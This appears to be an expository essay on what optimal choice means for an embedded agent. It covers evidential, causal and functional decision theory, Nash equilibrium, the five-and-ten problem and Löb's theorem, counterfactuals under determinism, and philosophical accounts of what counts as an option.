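# What "optimal" means for an agent that is part of the world it acts in

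## What does it mean to choose optimally from inside the world?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when its options lead to better and worse outcomes. Game theory extends it to situations where each agent's outcome also depends on what the others choose. In both fields, a choice is optimal when no available alternative is better. In most textbook cases the alternatives are obvious. For example, a gambler can bet on red or black, and a shopkeeper can charge any price above zero.

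The question becomes harder for an embedded agent, one that is a physical part of the world it reasons about and acts in. People, animals and robots are all embedded agents. Such an agent makes one choice, and that choice is an event in the world like any other. To call the choice optimal, a theorist has to compare it with choices that never happen and say what else would differ if one of them did. Decision theorists disagree about how to do this, and their disagreement carries over into game theory.

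### Maximising a function

The standard picture of a choice fits into one expression:

arg max f(a), for a in A

Here A is a set of actions, f is a function that gives the value of each action's outcome, and "arg max" stands for the action at which f is highest. If the bus is worth 4 to a commuter, walking 5 and cycling 7, the expression returns cycling. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents inside their environments, treats most optimisation as a variant of this, in which a function scores each candidate in a space and a search looks for one that scores highly.

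"Embedded Agency" illustrates choosing from outside the world with Alexei, who is playing a video game. The game is literally a function that takes button presses and returns pixels. If Alexei doesn't know which game he is playing, he keeps every possible game in mind and rules some out as he plays. For each candidate, he knows what any sequence of presses would produce, including sequences he will never enter. He doesn't have to think about himself, because he is not in the game.

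Demski and Garrabrant call agents of this kind dualistic because they stand outside their world and interact with it only through fixed inputs and outputs. Their main technical example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI sends out actions and receives observations and rewards. It chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across all computable environments, giving more weight to those that a short program can generate. AIXI itself is not computable, so it is a different kind of thing from anything in the environments it considers.

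Alexei's counterpart, Emmy, lives inside the environment she wants to improve, with no controller or screen. Her own workings and the action she takes are part of that environment. A complete description of her world would include that action and its result, but nothing about the actions she did not take. The function f therefore has a value only at the action she takes, while computing arg max requires its value at every action in A.

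Garrabrant gave a numerical example of this difficulty in the online discussion of abramdemski and Garrabrant (2018), *Decision Theory*, an earlier presentation of the same ideas. Suppose an agent proves that it will take a certain option with probability 1/2 and that its utility will be 7.5. Utility could then be 7.5 whatever the probability, but it could also rise from 5 to 10 as the probability goes from 0 to 1, or fall from 10 to 5. The agent should take the option if utility rises with the probability and avoid it if utility falls. Garrabrant's answer is that one value leaves the function undefined, unless the agent can divide up the universe so that other actions can replace the actual one.

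People who write decision problems divide the world into an agent and everything else without noticing. They describe a situation and compare how different agents fare in it. Demski and Garrabrant remark that these people have already done most of the work by separating the agent from the rest of the world and leaving a hole where an agent can go. This division is easy to make from outside the problem, but Emmy is inside it and cannot observe her functional relationship to her surroundings. Formal agents that lack a sound way to make the division can go wrong even when choosing between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Demski and Garrabrant argue that the puzzle would remain even if there were no correct answers about untaken actions and agents simply invented them, because intelligent agents do make decisions in the real world and a theory should be able to explain what they are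 doing.

### What a claim of optimality has to specify

A claim that some choice is optimal has three parts, which everyday speech mostly leaves out.

- The choice set contains the alternatives among which the choice is supposed to be best.
- The counterfactual rule determines what else would differ if the agent took a given alternative.
- The standpoint consists of the information and the preferences from which someone scores the alternatives.

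In chess all of this is obvious. The alternatives are the legal moves, the rest of the position stays as it is until the opponent replies, and the player to move wants to win and can see the whole board. Poker requires more care about the standpoint, because a call can be the best move given what the player knows and a terrible one given her opponent's cards.

A dualistic model includes the choice set and the counterfactual rule by construction. Alexei's alternatives are the buttons on the controller, and the game determines what each of them would do. His standpoint must still be specified, as it must for any agent. A model of Emmy's world includes neither the alternatives nor the rule, so the theorist must add them. Two theorists who add different ones can reach different verdicts about the same physical event even if neither has miscalculated.

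### Expected utility and its two readings

Agents rarely know what their acts will lead to. The usual remedy is to list the possible states of the world and to weight the utility of each outcome by a probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(s if a) · u(a, s), summed over all states s

The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by how probable each state is if the agent performs the act. The counterfactual rule determines what "if" means here.

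The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example of an agent who gets the "if" wrong. A student deciding whether to study for an exam reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and also if he is going to fail, so he had better not study. His mistake is to treat the probability of passing as fixed when it depends on whether he studies. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose passing is worth 10 and the effort of studying subtracts 1. If the probability of passing were a fixed p, studying would have an expected value of 10p − 1 and not studying would have 10p, so not studying would be better for every p. But if the probability is 0.9 when he studies and 0.4 when he doesn't, studying has an expected value of 8 and not studying has 4.

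A common precaution, found in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, is to define states that are independent of the acts. Passing and failing do not meet that condition. The precaution is not enough, though, because "independent" can mean either that the act does not influence the state or that the act is not evidence about it.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) takes the evidential reading. One should choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on its being done, and the "if" becomes an ordinary conditional probability:

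P(s if a) = P(s | a) = P(s and a) / P(a)

An act scores well when learning that one had performed it would be good news. The formula is undefined when P(a) is zero, and an agent that is certain of what it will do assigns probability zero to every other act. The philosopher Isaac Levi objected more broadly to any theory in which agents assign probabilities to their own acts while deliberating.

Causal decision theory (CDT) takes the other reading, that an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. The Alignment Forum's *Causal decision theories* describes the rule as a thought experiment in which we take the universe as it will be at the moment of the act, change only the physical act, and run the laws of physics forward. Robert Stalnaker proposed a formal version in a letter to David Lewis in 1972, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed it in print in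 1978. This version replaces P(s | a) with the probability of the conditional "if the agent were to do a, then s would obtain".

Such conditionals have a weakness. It may be false, or indeterminate, that a coin would land heads if somebody tossed it, and the same goes for tails, in which case the probabilities of the two conditionals need not add up to one. Lewis avoided the problem in 1981 by putting the causal information into the states themselves. He called each such state a dependency hypothesis: a maximally specific proposition K about how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present acts. The formula then reads

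EU(a) = Σ P(K) · u(K and a), summed over all dependency hypotheses K

Given the same states, evidential decision theory differs from Lewis's theory only in using P(K | a) where Lewis uses P(K). Lewis's agent doesn't change its beliefs about how outcomes causally depend on its actions as it compares options, whereas an evidential agent treats each option as evidence about that dependence.

In everyday cases the two formulas agree, because acts usually correlate with the outcomes they cause. They can disagree when an act is evidence of something it doesn't influence. If a coin has an unknown bias, for example, heads on the first toss is evidence of heads on the second, but the first toss doesn't affect the second. The Stanford entry sides with the causal theorists, on the grounds that a good decision aims at a good outcome rather than at evidence of one. Critics reply with cases such as Newcomb's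 problem, in which a reliable predictor rewards those who choose the act that is evidence of a good outcome.

These are not the only two readings. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare three questions an agent could ask. A CDT agent asks which physical act would cause the best outcome. An EDT agent asks which act would be the best news. An agent using their own functional decision theory (FDT) asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, given that the same output occurs everywhere the procedure runs. FDT changes the counterfactual rule, and it also changes the choice set, because the agent evaluates outputs of its decision procedure instead of physical acts.

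### Policies and equilibria

The choice set can also include policies, which are rules that assign an act, or a probability for each act, to every situation the agent might be in. An agent with two possible acts in each of ten situations has 1,024 deterministic policies and infinitely many randomized ones.

In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) solved a small three-player poker game in which every hand is a single card, high or low. He described each player by "behaviour parameters", the probabilities of each possible action in each situation. In the solution, the first player opens the betting with probability 0.308 on a high card and never on a low one. If nobody else has opened, the third player bluffs on a low card with probability 0.635. In these terms, whether the third player should bet now can be answered only as part of the whole pattern of betting, hers and everyone else's.

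Games call for two more definitions. A best response is a choice that maximises a player's expected payoff given a stated view of what the others will do. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others. Nash's condition is

pᵢ(σ) = max pᵢ(σ; rᵢ), over all strategies rᵢ, for every player i

where σ is the combination of strategies, pᵢ(σ) is player i's expected payoff from it, and (σ; rᵢ) is the same combination after player i alone has switched to rᵢ. In Nash (1950), *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, the two-page note that introduced the idea, one combination "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and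 finitely many pure strategies has at least one, provided that players may randomise.

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below shows the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

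Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Suppose the column player cooperates with probability q. The row player then expects 2q from cooperating and 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q from defecting. Defecting is better by 1 for every value of q, so the row player's only best response is to always defect. By symmetry, the same is true for the column player. Both players therefore get 1, though each would have got 2 if both had cooperated.

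In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this type a hundred times. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they seem to have been interested in the game because they saw it as a counterexample to the idea that the Nash equilibria of a game are its natural solutions.

Which payoffs a player compares depends on the counterfactual rule. In Nash's definition the other players' strategies are "held fixed" while one player considers a change, so the row player compares the two payoffs in a column, 2 with 3 or 0 with 1. A player who expected the other to match her move, perhaps because the two reason alike, could instead compare 2 with 1 along the diagonal and would find cooperation better.

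*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explicitly connects this rule to the agent's position in the world. It argues that Nash equilibrium rests on CDT and on agents that treat their own policies as separate from the world. The paper instead models learners that hold beliefs about whole universes, themselves included, and predict their own actions as well as what they will perceive. To turn such a forecast into a function from actions to outcomes, something must determine what the agent would perceive after each action, including those it expects not to take. The paper's agents treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents, in line with EDT, so they don't hold the others' strategies fixed when they consider a change.

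The questions therefore need to be answered in order. An embedded agent first needs a way to compare what it does with what it could do instead, which depends on whether an option is a single act, a policy, the output of an algorithm or an entire program. Different answers lead to different verdicts, so we next need grounds for choosing among them. Only then can we say which combinations of choices are stable when several such agents interact.

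## Why is it hard for an embedded agent to compare its alternatives?

An embedded agent that reasons about the world can also reason about itself, so it may work out what it is going to do before it does it. This makes it hard for the agent to compare that action with the alternatives. If it is certain that it will not take some action A, then A has probability zero, and the probability of any outcome given A is 0/0, which is undefined.

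An agent that reasons by proof can reach contradictory conclusions about an action it won't take. In ordinary logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. So once the agent has proved that it won't take an action, it can prove both that taking it would make the agent rich and that taking it would make the agent poor.

An agent needs little self-knowledge to run into this problem. Chris Leong (2019), in the online post *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, points out that an agent that knows the situation and knows that it maximises utility can deduce its own choice, unless two options tie. Standard Bayesian models make the problem worse because they assign probability 1 to every logical truth. What a given program outputs is a logical truth, so a Bayesian agent that knows its own source code also knows its action. Demski and Garrabrant add that more realistic agents, which don't know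 every logical truth, may still have the problem.

### The five-and-ten problem

The standard example is an agent that cares only about money and must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. Demski and Garrabrant write the problem as two programs, each of which can refer to the other's source code.

The universe program, U, returns 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5. The agent program, A, spends some time searching for a proof of a sentence of this form, where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10:

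"If A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y."

If the agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. This design seems sensible, since one would expect the agent to discover that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 10, and so take the ten.

If the search is long enough, however, the agent always takes the five. The reason is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955 and which holds, as *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) states it, for any formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers. Write □S for "S is provable". The theorem is

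□(□S → S) → □S

Löb's theorem shows that a system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" only for sentences S that it can also prove. This is surprising because the statement sounds like something a trustworthy system could assert about any sentence.

Let S be the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". The second half looks wrong.

1. Suppose that S is provable. Then a long enough search finds a proof of it, or of another sentence in which x is greater than y.
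2. The agent therefore returns 5, and so does the universe. This makes the first half of S true.
3. Since the agent returns 5, "A() = 10" is false. A conditional with a false antecedent is true, so the second half of S is true as well.
4. So if S is provable, S is true. The agent's proof system can follow this reasoning itself, which means that it proves □S → S.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S. The agent finds the proof and takes the five.

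Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and they use "spurious counterfactual" for the same kind of error in agents that don't reason by proof.

All five steps are logically valid. The mistake is in how the agent uses the sentence in step 3. "If A() = 10 then U() = 0" is true only because the agent doesn't return 10, yet the agent's code treats the 0 as the payoff it would get for returning 10. The sentence would be true with any number in place of the 0, whereas the 5 it is compared with is the payoff the universe program actually produces. The agent can also prove "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" by reading the universe program. The two conditionals don't contradict each other because the agent never returns 10. Its code acts on the first proof it finds in which 5 has the higher payoff.

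Searching longer doesn't help, because it makes the agent more likely to find the spurious proof. The sentence that the proof establishes is true, so no later discovery will refute it. And because the agent doesn't take the ten, it never sees what would have happened if it had.

The example does depend on a quirk of the code, which makes ten the default and five the action that follows a proof. An agent could instead look for any proof of its actions' consequences, shortest proofs first, and then take the better action. In the simple universe above, this agent takes the ten because the non-spurious proof is very short. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they hardly get longer when the universe gets more complicated. If we replace the universe with a program that is provably equivalent but harder to predict, the shortest proof is a spurious one that bypasses the complicated part. *A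 Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against the broader hope that short proofs pick out the real consequences of an action. In its universe, one action pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't, any other action pays 5, and judging by proof length selects a consequence that intuitively isn't real.

People don't seem to have this trouble. Someone who knows she will take the ten may have odd ideas about what would have to be true for her to take the five, such as "I'd have to be blind". These ideas do no harm, because the five still looks bad to her and she takes the ten. The formal agent has equally absurd ideas about the action it doesn't take, but that action is the better one.

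### Four repairs and what they cost

The spurious proof depends on Löb's theorem, so one possible fix is a logic in which the theorem doesn't hold. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) traces the theorem to sentences that refer to their own provability, together with three assumptions: an agent believes what follows from its beliefs, believes that it has those beliefs, and believes every theorem of its logic. Most formal models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use logics that include all three. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid the theorem. Such a logic would block step 5, but it wouldn't tell the agent what the ten is worth. An agent that learned some other way that it was going to take the five could still derive anything from "if I take the ten".

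#### Adding uncertainty and exploring

Another common suggestion, that no real agent is certain of its own action because hardware can fail, removes the 0/0 but doesn't ensure that the resulting number is sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, which would also cause other serious problems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, but a damaged agent loses 100 whichever path it takes. Since the agent would go right only if damaged, it expects 10 − 100 = −90 from going right. So it goes left, and its habit of going left is the only reason the right path looks so bad. Uncertainty doesn't help an agent that relies on proofs either, because if it is 95% sure that it faces a five-and-ten problem, it can still find the spurious proof by assuming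 that it does.

The agent can make itself take every action now and then, rather than wait for a fault. This is known as epsilon-exploration, after the Greek letter for the small probability of exploring. An agent that faces similar problems often enough will then learn from experience what each action leads to. This works only if the agent cannot predict when it is about to explore. Otherwise it could prove on ordinary occasions that it would act as usual, and the old problem would return. It could also treat exploration as a separate kind of case and never apply what it learned there to ordinary decisions. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule under which an agent that becomes too sure of its next action takes a different one. Theories of learning agents often assume a little uncertainty of this sort.

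An agent that takes the $5 instead of the $10 in 2% of rounds loses ten cents a round on average. The method also needs many rounds, so it doesn't help an agent that makes a decision only once.

A more serious problem is that the agent may learn the wrong lessons from exploring. Suppose an agent that explores applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer is an excellent judge of character or can read the agent's source code. The interviewer won't hire anyone disposed to steal. A theft that comes out of random exploration may still go well for the agent, because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it or sees no point in punishing an anomaly. The agent would then learn that stealing is beneficial, even though a policy of stealing would keep it from being hired. Exploration shows what happens when an agent takes an action unpredictably, which can differ from what happens when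 it takes the same action as part of its normal behaviour.

#### Defying the proof

A proof-based agent can also protect its alternatives by defying proofs about its own actions. Before it looks for consequences, it searches for proofs that it will not take a given action, and if it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe". *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes it as a form of diagonalisation and says that, in general, an agent must be willing to defy a proof about its own action to avoid spurious proofs.

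If the agent's proof system proves only truths, the agent never has to apply the rule. A proof that it will not take the ten would cause it to take the ten, so there can't be such a proof. The rule blocks step 3 of the argument above, which moved from "S is provable" to "the agent does not return 10", because the agent would now return 10 if its system proved that it wouldn't. To rule this case out, the system would have to prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can do so.

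The drawback is that the agent cannot prove in its own system what it will do, even when the answer is obvious to everyone else. The rule also applies no matter how bad the action is, so if a flaw in the proof system produced a proof that the agent would not walk off a cliff, the agent would walk off it.

#### Forgetting

Leong regards the chicken rule as a trick that lets an agent act as though it had forgotten something. He proposes that the agent, or someone evaluating it, instead explicitly erase enough information about the agent that several actions are consistent with what remains.

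Leong distinguishes two ways to imagine a different choice. One is a decision counterfactual, the kind used in causal decision theory (CDT), which changes only the act. If someone in fact defects in the Prisoner's Dilemma, CDT imagines a person who is a defector right up to the decision and then inexplicably cooperates. Leong considers this inconsistent, though often a good approximation. The other is a raw counterfactual, a complete and consistent model of a world in which the agent was a different kind of agent all along.

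The five-and-ten problem then becomes easy. The agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the five with some probability p and the ten with probability 1 − p. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is zero. The agent doesn't need to explore, and forgetting that it is a utility maximiser doesn't lower its payoff.

In other problems it matters how much the agent erases. Leong considers an agent whose choice now determines which choice it will face later. After one option it can pick 1,000 or 2,000 dollars, and after the other it can pick nothing or 10 million. If the agent forgets that it maximises utility, it no longer knows what it would pick later, so the first choice has no definite value. Leong proposes evaluating a single policy that covers all the choices.

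Leong gives no general rule for what to erase. He suggests that the right information to erase is whatever leaves a set of perfectly consistent alternatives, and that if nothing does, there is no decision problem. As a first approximation, he expects the method to work where the reward depends only on what an agent does or what others predict it will do. It wouldn't suit a problem that rewards agents for picking the first option alphabetically and punishes anyone who reasons differently.

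In a later post, *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems*, Leong separates the agent inside a problem from an observer outside it who compares how various agents would do. The observer can compare agents that take the five with agents that take the ten without contradiction, because the observer isn't one of them. This gives a clear standard for judging an agent, but it may not help the agent itself, which has to decide what to forget while it still knows it.

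### When the past and the laws leave one choice

Philosophers have reached the same difficulty without any programs or proofs. Laws of nature are deterministic if any two worlds that obey them are either exactly alike at all times or never exactly alike. McNamara explains in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* that, under such laws, if anything were different now, including somebody's choice, either the distant past would be different or something would have violated the laws. This is awkward for causal decision theory because, as Wolfgang Schwarz observes in his 2014 post *Decision-making under determinism*, we want to hold fixed everything outside our causal control when we compare options. The past and the laws are both outside our control, but holding both fixed leaves only one option.

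On David Lewis's account, the closest world in which someone acts differently matches ours until shortly before the act, when a small miracle breaks our laws, such as one extra neuron firing. Events then follow our laws again. Cian Dorr instead keeps the laws and changes the past, but only in its microscopic details. McNamara notes that causal decision theorists almost always use Lewis's account. For everyday choices it hardly matters which account they use, since neither an extra neuron firing nor a microscopic change to the past affects whether pressing the button starts the washing machine.

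#### Ahmed's bet on the past

Arif Ahmed constructed a choice in which it does matter. In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, a draft of an argument he published in 2014, Suzie must raise her hand to take Bet 1 or lower it to take Bet 2. Both are bets on a proposition P, which is that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, determines that she now lowers her hand. Suzie is certain of determinism but doesn't know which bet she will take. Her winnings in dollars are:

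| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 (raise hand) | 10 | −1 |
| Bet 2 (lower hand) | 1 | −10 |

Suzie can't affect the state of the world 10 million years ago, so if she follows CDT, she uses the same probability c for P when evaluating both bets. The expected value in dollars is 10c − (1 − c) = 11c − 1 for Bet 1 and c − 10(1 − c) = 11c − 10 for Bet 2, so Bet 1 is better by 9 dollars whatever c is.

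Yet Suzie can work out in advance that she will lose a dollar if she takes Bet 1, because P is false if the past didn't determine her to take Bet 2. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins a dollar. She can't win or lose 10 dollars. Ahmed concludes that Suzie should take Bet 2 and that CDT is false. An EDT agent takes Bet 2, since it compares losing a dollar with winning one.

A defender of CDT might suggest that Suzie delete the two impossible outcomes, but Ahmed argues that CDT doesn't allow this. Before she decides, she gives some probability to P. Raising her hand wouldn't change whether P is true, so CDT requires her to use that probability when she evaluates Bet 1, and she can't delete the outcome without giving up the causal rule.

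Ahmed also explains why his case should trouble people who are comfortable with CDT's advice to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Plenty of thoughtful people would take both boxes even against an infallible predictor, but everyone Ahmed asked about Suzie, in seminars and in pubs, preferred Bet 2. The case doesn't need a supernatural predictor, only an agent who believes in determinism, as many ordinary people do. It also works without strict determinism. Suppose the laws make it 80% likely that a past state Q obtained if someone takes Bet 2, but only 20% likely if they take Bet 1. Bet 1 pays $3 if Q obtained and loses $1 otherwise, while Bet 2 pays $1 if Q obtained and loses $3 otherwise. Bet 1 is better by $2 whether or not Q obtained, but people who take it lose 20 cents on average, while those who take Bet 2 gain 20 cents.

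#### Ignoring outcomes that would break the laws

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, agree with Ahmed that Suzie should take Bet 2 but think a causal theory can yield this answer. They accept that "if I took Bet 1, I would win 10 dollars" may be true but deny that it gives Suzie a reason to take Bet 1, since she knows she could win the 10 dollars only if the laws were different, and acting in that hope is wishful thinking.

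Under their Selective Causal Decision Theory, the agent first sets aside any combination of an act and a state that it knows would require violating the laws. For each act, it then rescales its probabilities over the remaining states and calculates causal expected utility in the usual way. For Bet 1, Suzie sets aside the state in which P is true, which leaves a certain loss of 1. For Bet 2, she sets aside the state in which P is false, which leaves a certain gain of 1.

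This looks much like EDT, and for Suzie the two theories produce the same numbers. Sandgren and Williamson answer that their agent ignores an outcome because of what it believes the laws permit, not because the act would be evidence against that outcome. The theories therefore differ in an ordinary Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time. As far as the agent knows, no outcome would break a law, so it ignores none and takes both boxes. Sandgren and Williamson disagree with Ahmed about whether a causal theorist may use facts about the actual world to rule out outcomes before asking what would happen if she acted differently. Ahmed thinks this abandons CDT, while they think it only refines the theory.

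The proposal has the most difficulty when the agent is almost certain. Suppose the agent is 99% confident that P determines Bet 2 and that P's falsehood determines Bet 1. If it may ignore an outcome only when it is certain that the outcome breaks a law, it goes back to Bet 1, although nearly everyone who takes that bet would lose. If high confidence is enough, the theory needs a cut-off, and it is hard to see why 99% should count when 98.99% doesn't. Sandgren and Williamson don't commit to either answer. Solomon's *Causal Decision Theory, Two-Boxing, and Deliberation-Compatibilism* raises several doubts about whether their theory recommends taking both boxes in every version of Newcomb's problem.

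#### Betting on the laws themselves

A related case of Ahmed's shows the problem with Lewis's small miracles more directly. A scientist is almost certain that a deterministic system of laws, L, is true. She must either endorse or deny L in a paper, and she cares only about being right. Clearly she should endorse it. But suppose L is true and she does endorse it. On Lewis's account, if she had denied L, a miracle would have made L false, and she would have been right to deny it. Whenever endorsing L would make her right, so would denying it, and CDT therefore permits her to deny a theory she firmly believes.

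Dorr's account avoids this result by keeping the laws fixed, but *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (Williamson and Sandgren, 2021) shows that a similar problem then arises for claims about the past. If the scientist's paper is about whether the universe was ever in a certain exact state, Dorr's account permits her to deny what she believes on that question.

One of Williamson and Sandgren's preferred remedies lets the scientist consider impossible worlds, in which the past and the laws are just as they are here but she does something else. Such a world contains a contradiction, and in ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything. To keep the contradiction local, they count a world as further from ours the more impossibilities it contains. A world in which Hobbes secretly squared the circle is then fairly close to ours, while a world in which every sentence is true is very far away.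 The five-and-ten agent has no such restriction, so for that agent the single falsehood "I take the ten" makes every sentence about the ten true. Demski and Garrabrant likewise conclude that a theory for agents who can prove their own actions has to cover logically impossible cases, which most accounts of counterfactuals exclude. Functional decision theory has to cover them too, because it involves supposing that an algorithm returns an output it doesn't return.

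Williamson and Sandgren's other remedy is to read the scientist's claim as a claim about the laws of the actual world, so that it would stay true even if she acted differently. *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking* (Gallow, 2022) develops a third approach, a theory of conditionals on which neither the laws nor the initial state of the universe would have been different if one had chosen otherwise.

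Philosophers still dispute whether any of this saves CDT as its supporters understand it. Elga (2021), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, argues that supporters must give up either affirming, when asked, a deterministic theory they are confident in or always taking both boxes when that is causally better, though they would like to keep both. Fusco (2024), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, replies by treating the laws of nature as a kind of predictor and rejecting an assumption in Elga's proof about how an agent should revise its beliefs when it supposes that it acts.

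#### Whether these are choices at all

Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce defended CDT in another way, by denying that Suzie has a decision to make. If each state of the world allows only one act, she can find out what she is going to do, but she can't choose it, and CDT has no advice to get wrong. Sandgren and Williamson object that this would rule out too much. They describe a choice between three acts in which each possible state excludes just one of them:

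| | P (excludes A₁) | Q (excludes A₂) | R (excludes A₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| A₂ | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| A₃ | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The agent can choose between two acts in every state, so even Joyce should count this as a decision. An agent that follows ordinary CDT and considers the three states equally likely expects about 33 from A₁ and about 7 from each of the others. It chooses A₁ because of the 100, which it can't get. Under the selective theory, A₁ is worth 0 and the other two are worth 10 each.

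Joyce's version of the defence is more careful than Sobel's, because it depends on how the agent describes its situation. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella has no choice to make if she lists states such as "it rains and the laws determine that I take the umbrella", but she does if she lists only "rain" and "no rain". Joyce thinks she should normally use the coarser list, which she can do because she cares only whether she gets wet, not what the laws determine. Suzie can't use a coarser list, because her winnings depend on the facts it would leave out.

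## What can count as an option?

Joyce's defence of CDT depends on how an agent lists the states of the world. The list of options matters just as much, and the expected utility formula can't supply it, because it assigns a number to every proposition. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, gives the example of the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. Its expected utility is very high, but nobody can bring it about now, so it isn't something anyone ought to do.

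Decision theorists usually start with a given set of options and rank them. *Options as mentalia* (2026), a conference abstract, still describes philosophical work on where the options come from as scarce. In that work, the main candidates for an agent's options are the bodily acts it can perform, the acts it is sure it can perform, and the decisions it can make.

### Bodily acts

The simplest view is that an agent's options are whatever it is able to do. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, thinks this is almost correct but shows that it matters how the act is described. Suppose you find a shrub whose berries are blueberries, but you think they are probably poisonous tutsan berries. If you eat one, you eat a blueberry, so you are able to eat a blueberry.

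Suppose eating a blueberry is worth 1, eating a tutsan berry is worth −100, eating nothing is worth 0, and you are 80% sure the berries on this shrub are tutsan. If one of your options is "eat a blueberry", its expected utility is 1, because eating a blueberry carries no risk of poisoning, so it ranks above eating nothing. If the option is instead "eat a berry from this shrub", its expected utility is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−100) = −79.8. Only the second description accounts for the risk. A description can also be too vague. For example, "eat something" doesn't distinguish eating the berry from eating a cracker in your bag.

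Hedden has a similar case. Jane is hiking and comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it but seriously doubts that she can. Fording the creek means getting across, so its expected utility leaves out the possibility that she tries and the water sweeps her away. Hedden concludes that fording the creek isn't one of her options, although she could do it. He attributes the view he is attacking to Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis, but Schwarz thinks this misreads them.

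### Acts the agent is sure of

Hedden at first required that an agent believe she can perform each of her options. This rules out fording the creek for Jane, but the requirement is too weak. Someone may correctly believe that she can walk a tightrope across a canyon, yet have enough doubt that staying off it is sensible. If crossing counts as an option, its expected utility leaves out the possibility that she falls. Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, reports that Hedden later dropped the requirement because he found no way to answer this kind of objection.

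Schwarz shows that being certain you can do something isn't enough to make it an option either. Suppose you know that one of two berries is a blueberry and the other a tutsan berry, but not which is which. You can be certain that some decision open to you would result in your eating the blueberry, but "eat the blueberry" is no use as an option because you don't know which berry to pick up. A stricter test, which rightly excludes "eat the blueberry", is whether you could become certain of the proposition merely by making a decision.

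But ordinary bodily acts fail it too. Schwarz is nearly sure that he can raise his arms, but there is a small chance that his muscles have just stopped working. Suppose he gives paralysis a probability of 1% and a value of −1,000, and gives the effort of raising his arms a value of −1 (the numbers are again invented). If he raises his arms, he isn't paralysed, so raising them scores −1. Not raising them leaves the 1% chance in place and scores about −10. By this calculation, he should raise his arms to avoid being paralysed, which is absurd.

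Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman shows a further difficulty. The marksman adjusts his stance to the wind and the quality of his rifle, in effect choosing among thousands of settings of his joints. Listing all his options would take a separate proposition for each setting, and he would have to be able to become certain of any of them just by choosing it. It is hard to think what those propositions could be.

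### Decisions

Hedden himself argues that your options are all and only the decisions you can make now. This solves the problem in the example of the arms. Deciding to raise them doesn't rule out paralysis, so that decision scores about −11, which is worse than the −10 for doing nothing.

It also deals with cases in which the decision itself has consequences. Suppose you would like to skip church, and you believe that God punishes people who decide to stay home but not people who oversleep. Staying home may look attractive, because you might do it by oversleeping. But you are deliberating about whether to decide to stay home, and that decision looks bad because you believe God would punish you for it.

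Hedden's main argument is that agents with the same beliefs and desires should have the same options. Suppose Jane has a twin with exactly the same beliefs and desires who faces a creek of her own but can't ford it. If options depend on physical ability, the two may have different options, and one of them could be irrational for turning back while the other is not. Hedden finds this implausible. He also holds that an agent must be able to take any option it has. Decisions seem to meet both conditions. On the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, for instance, you can make any decision that you don't believe would be ineffective, so the decisions open to you depend only on your beliefs.

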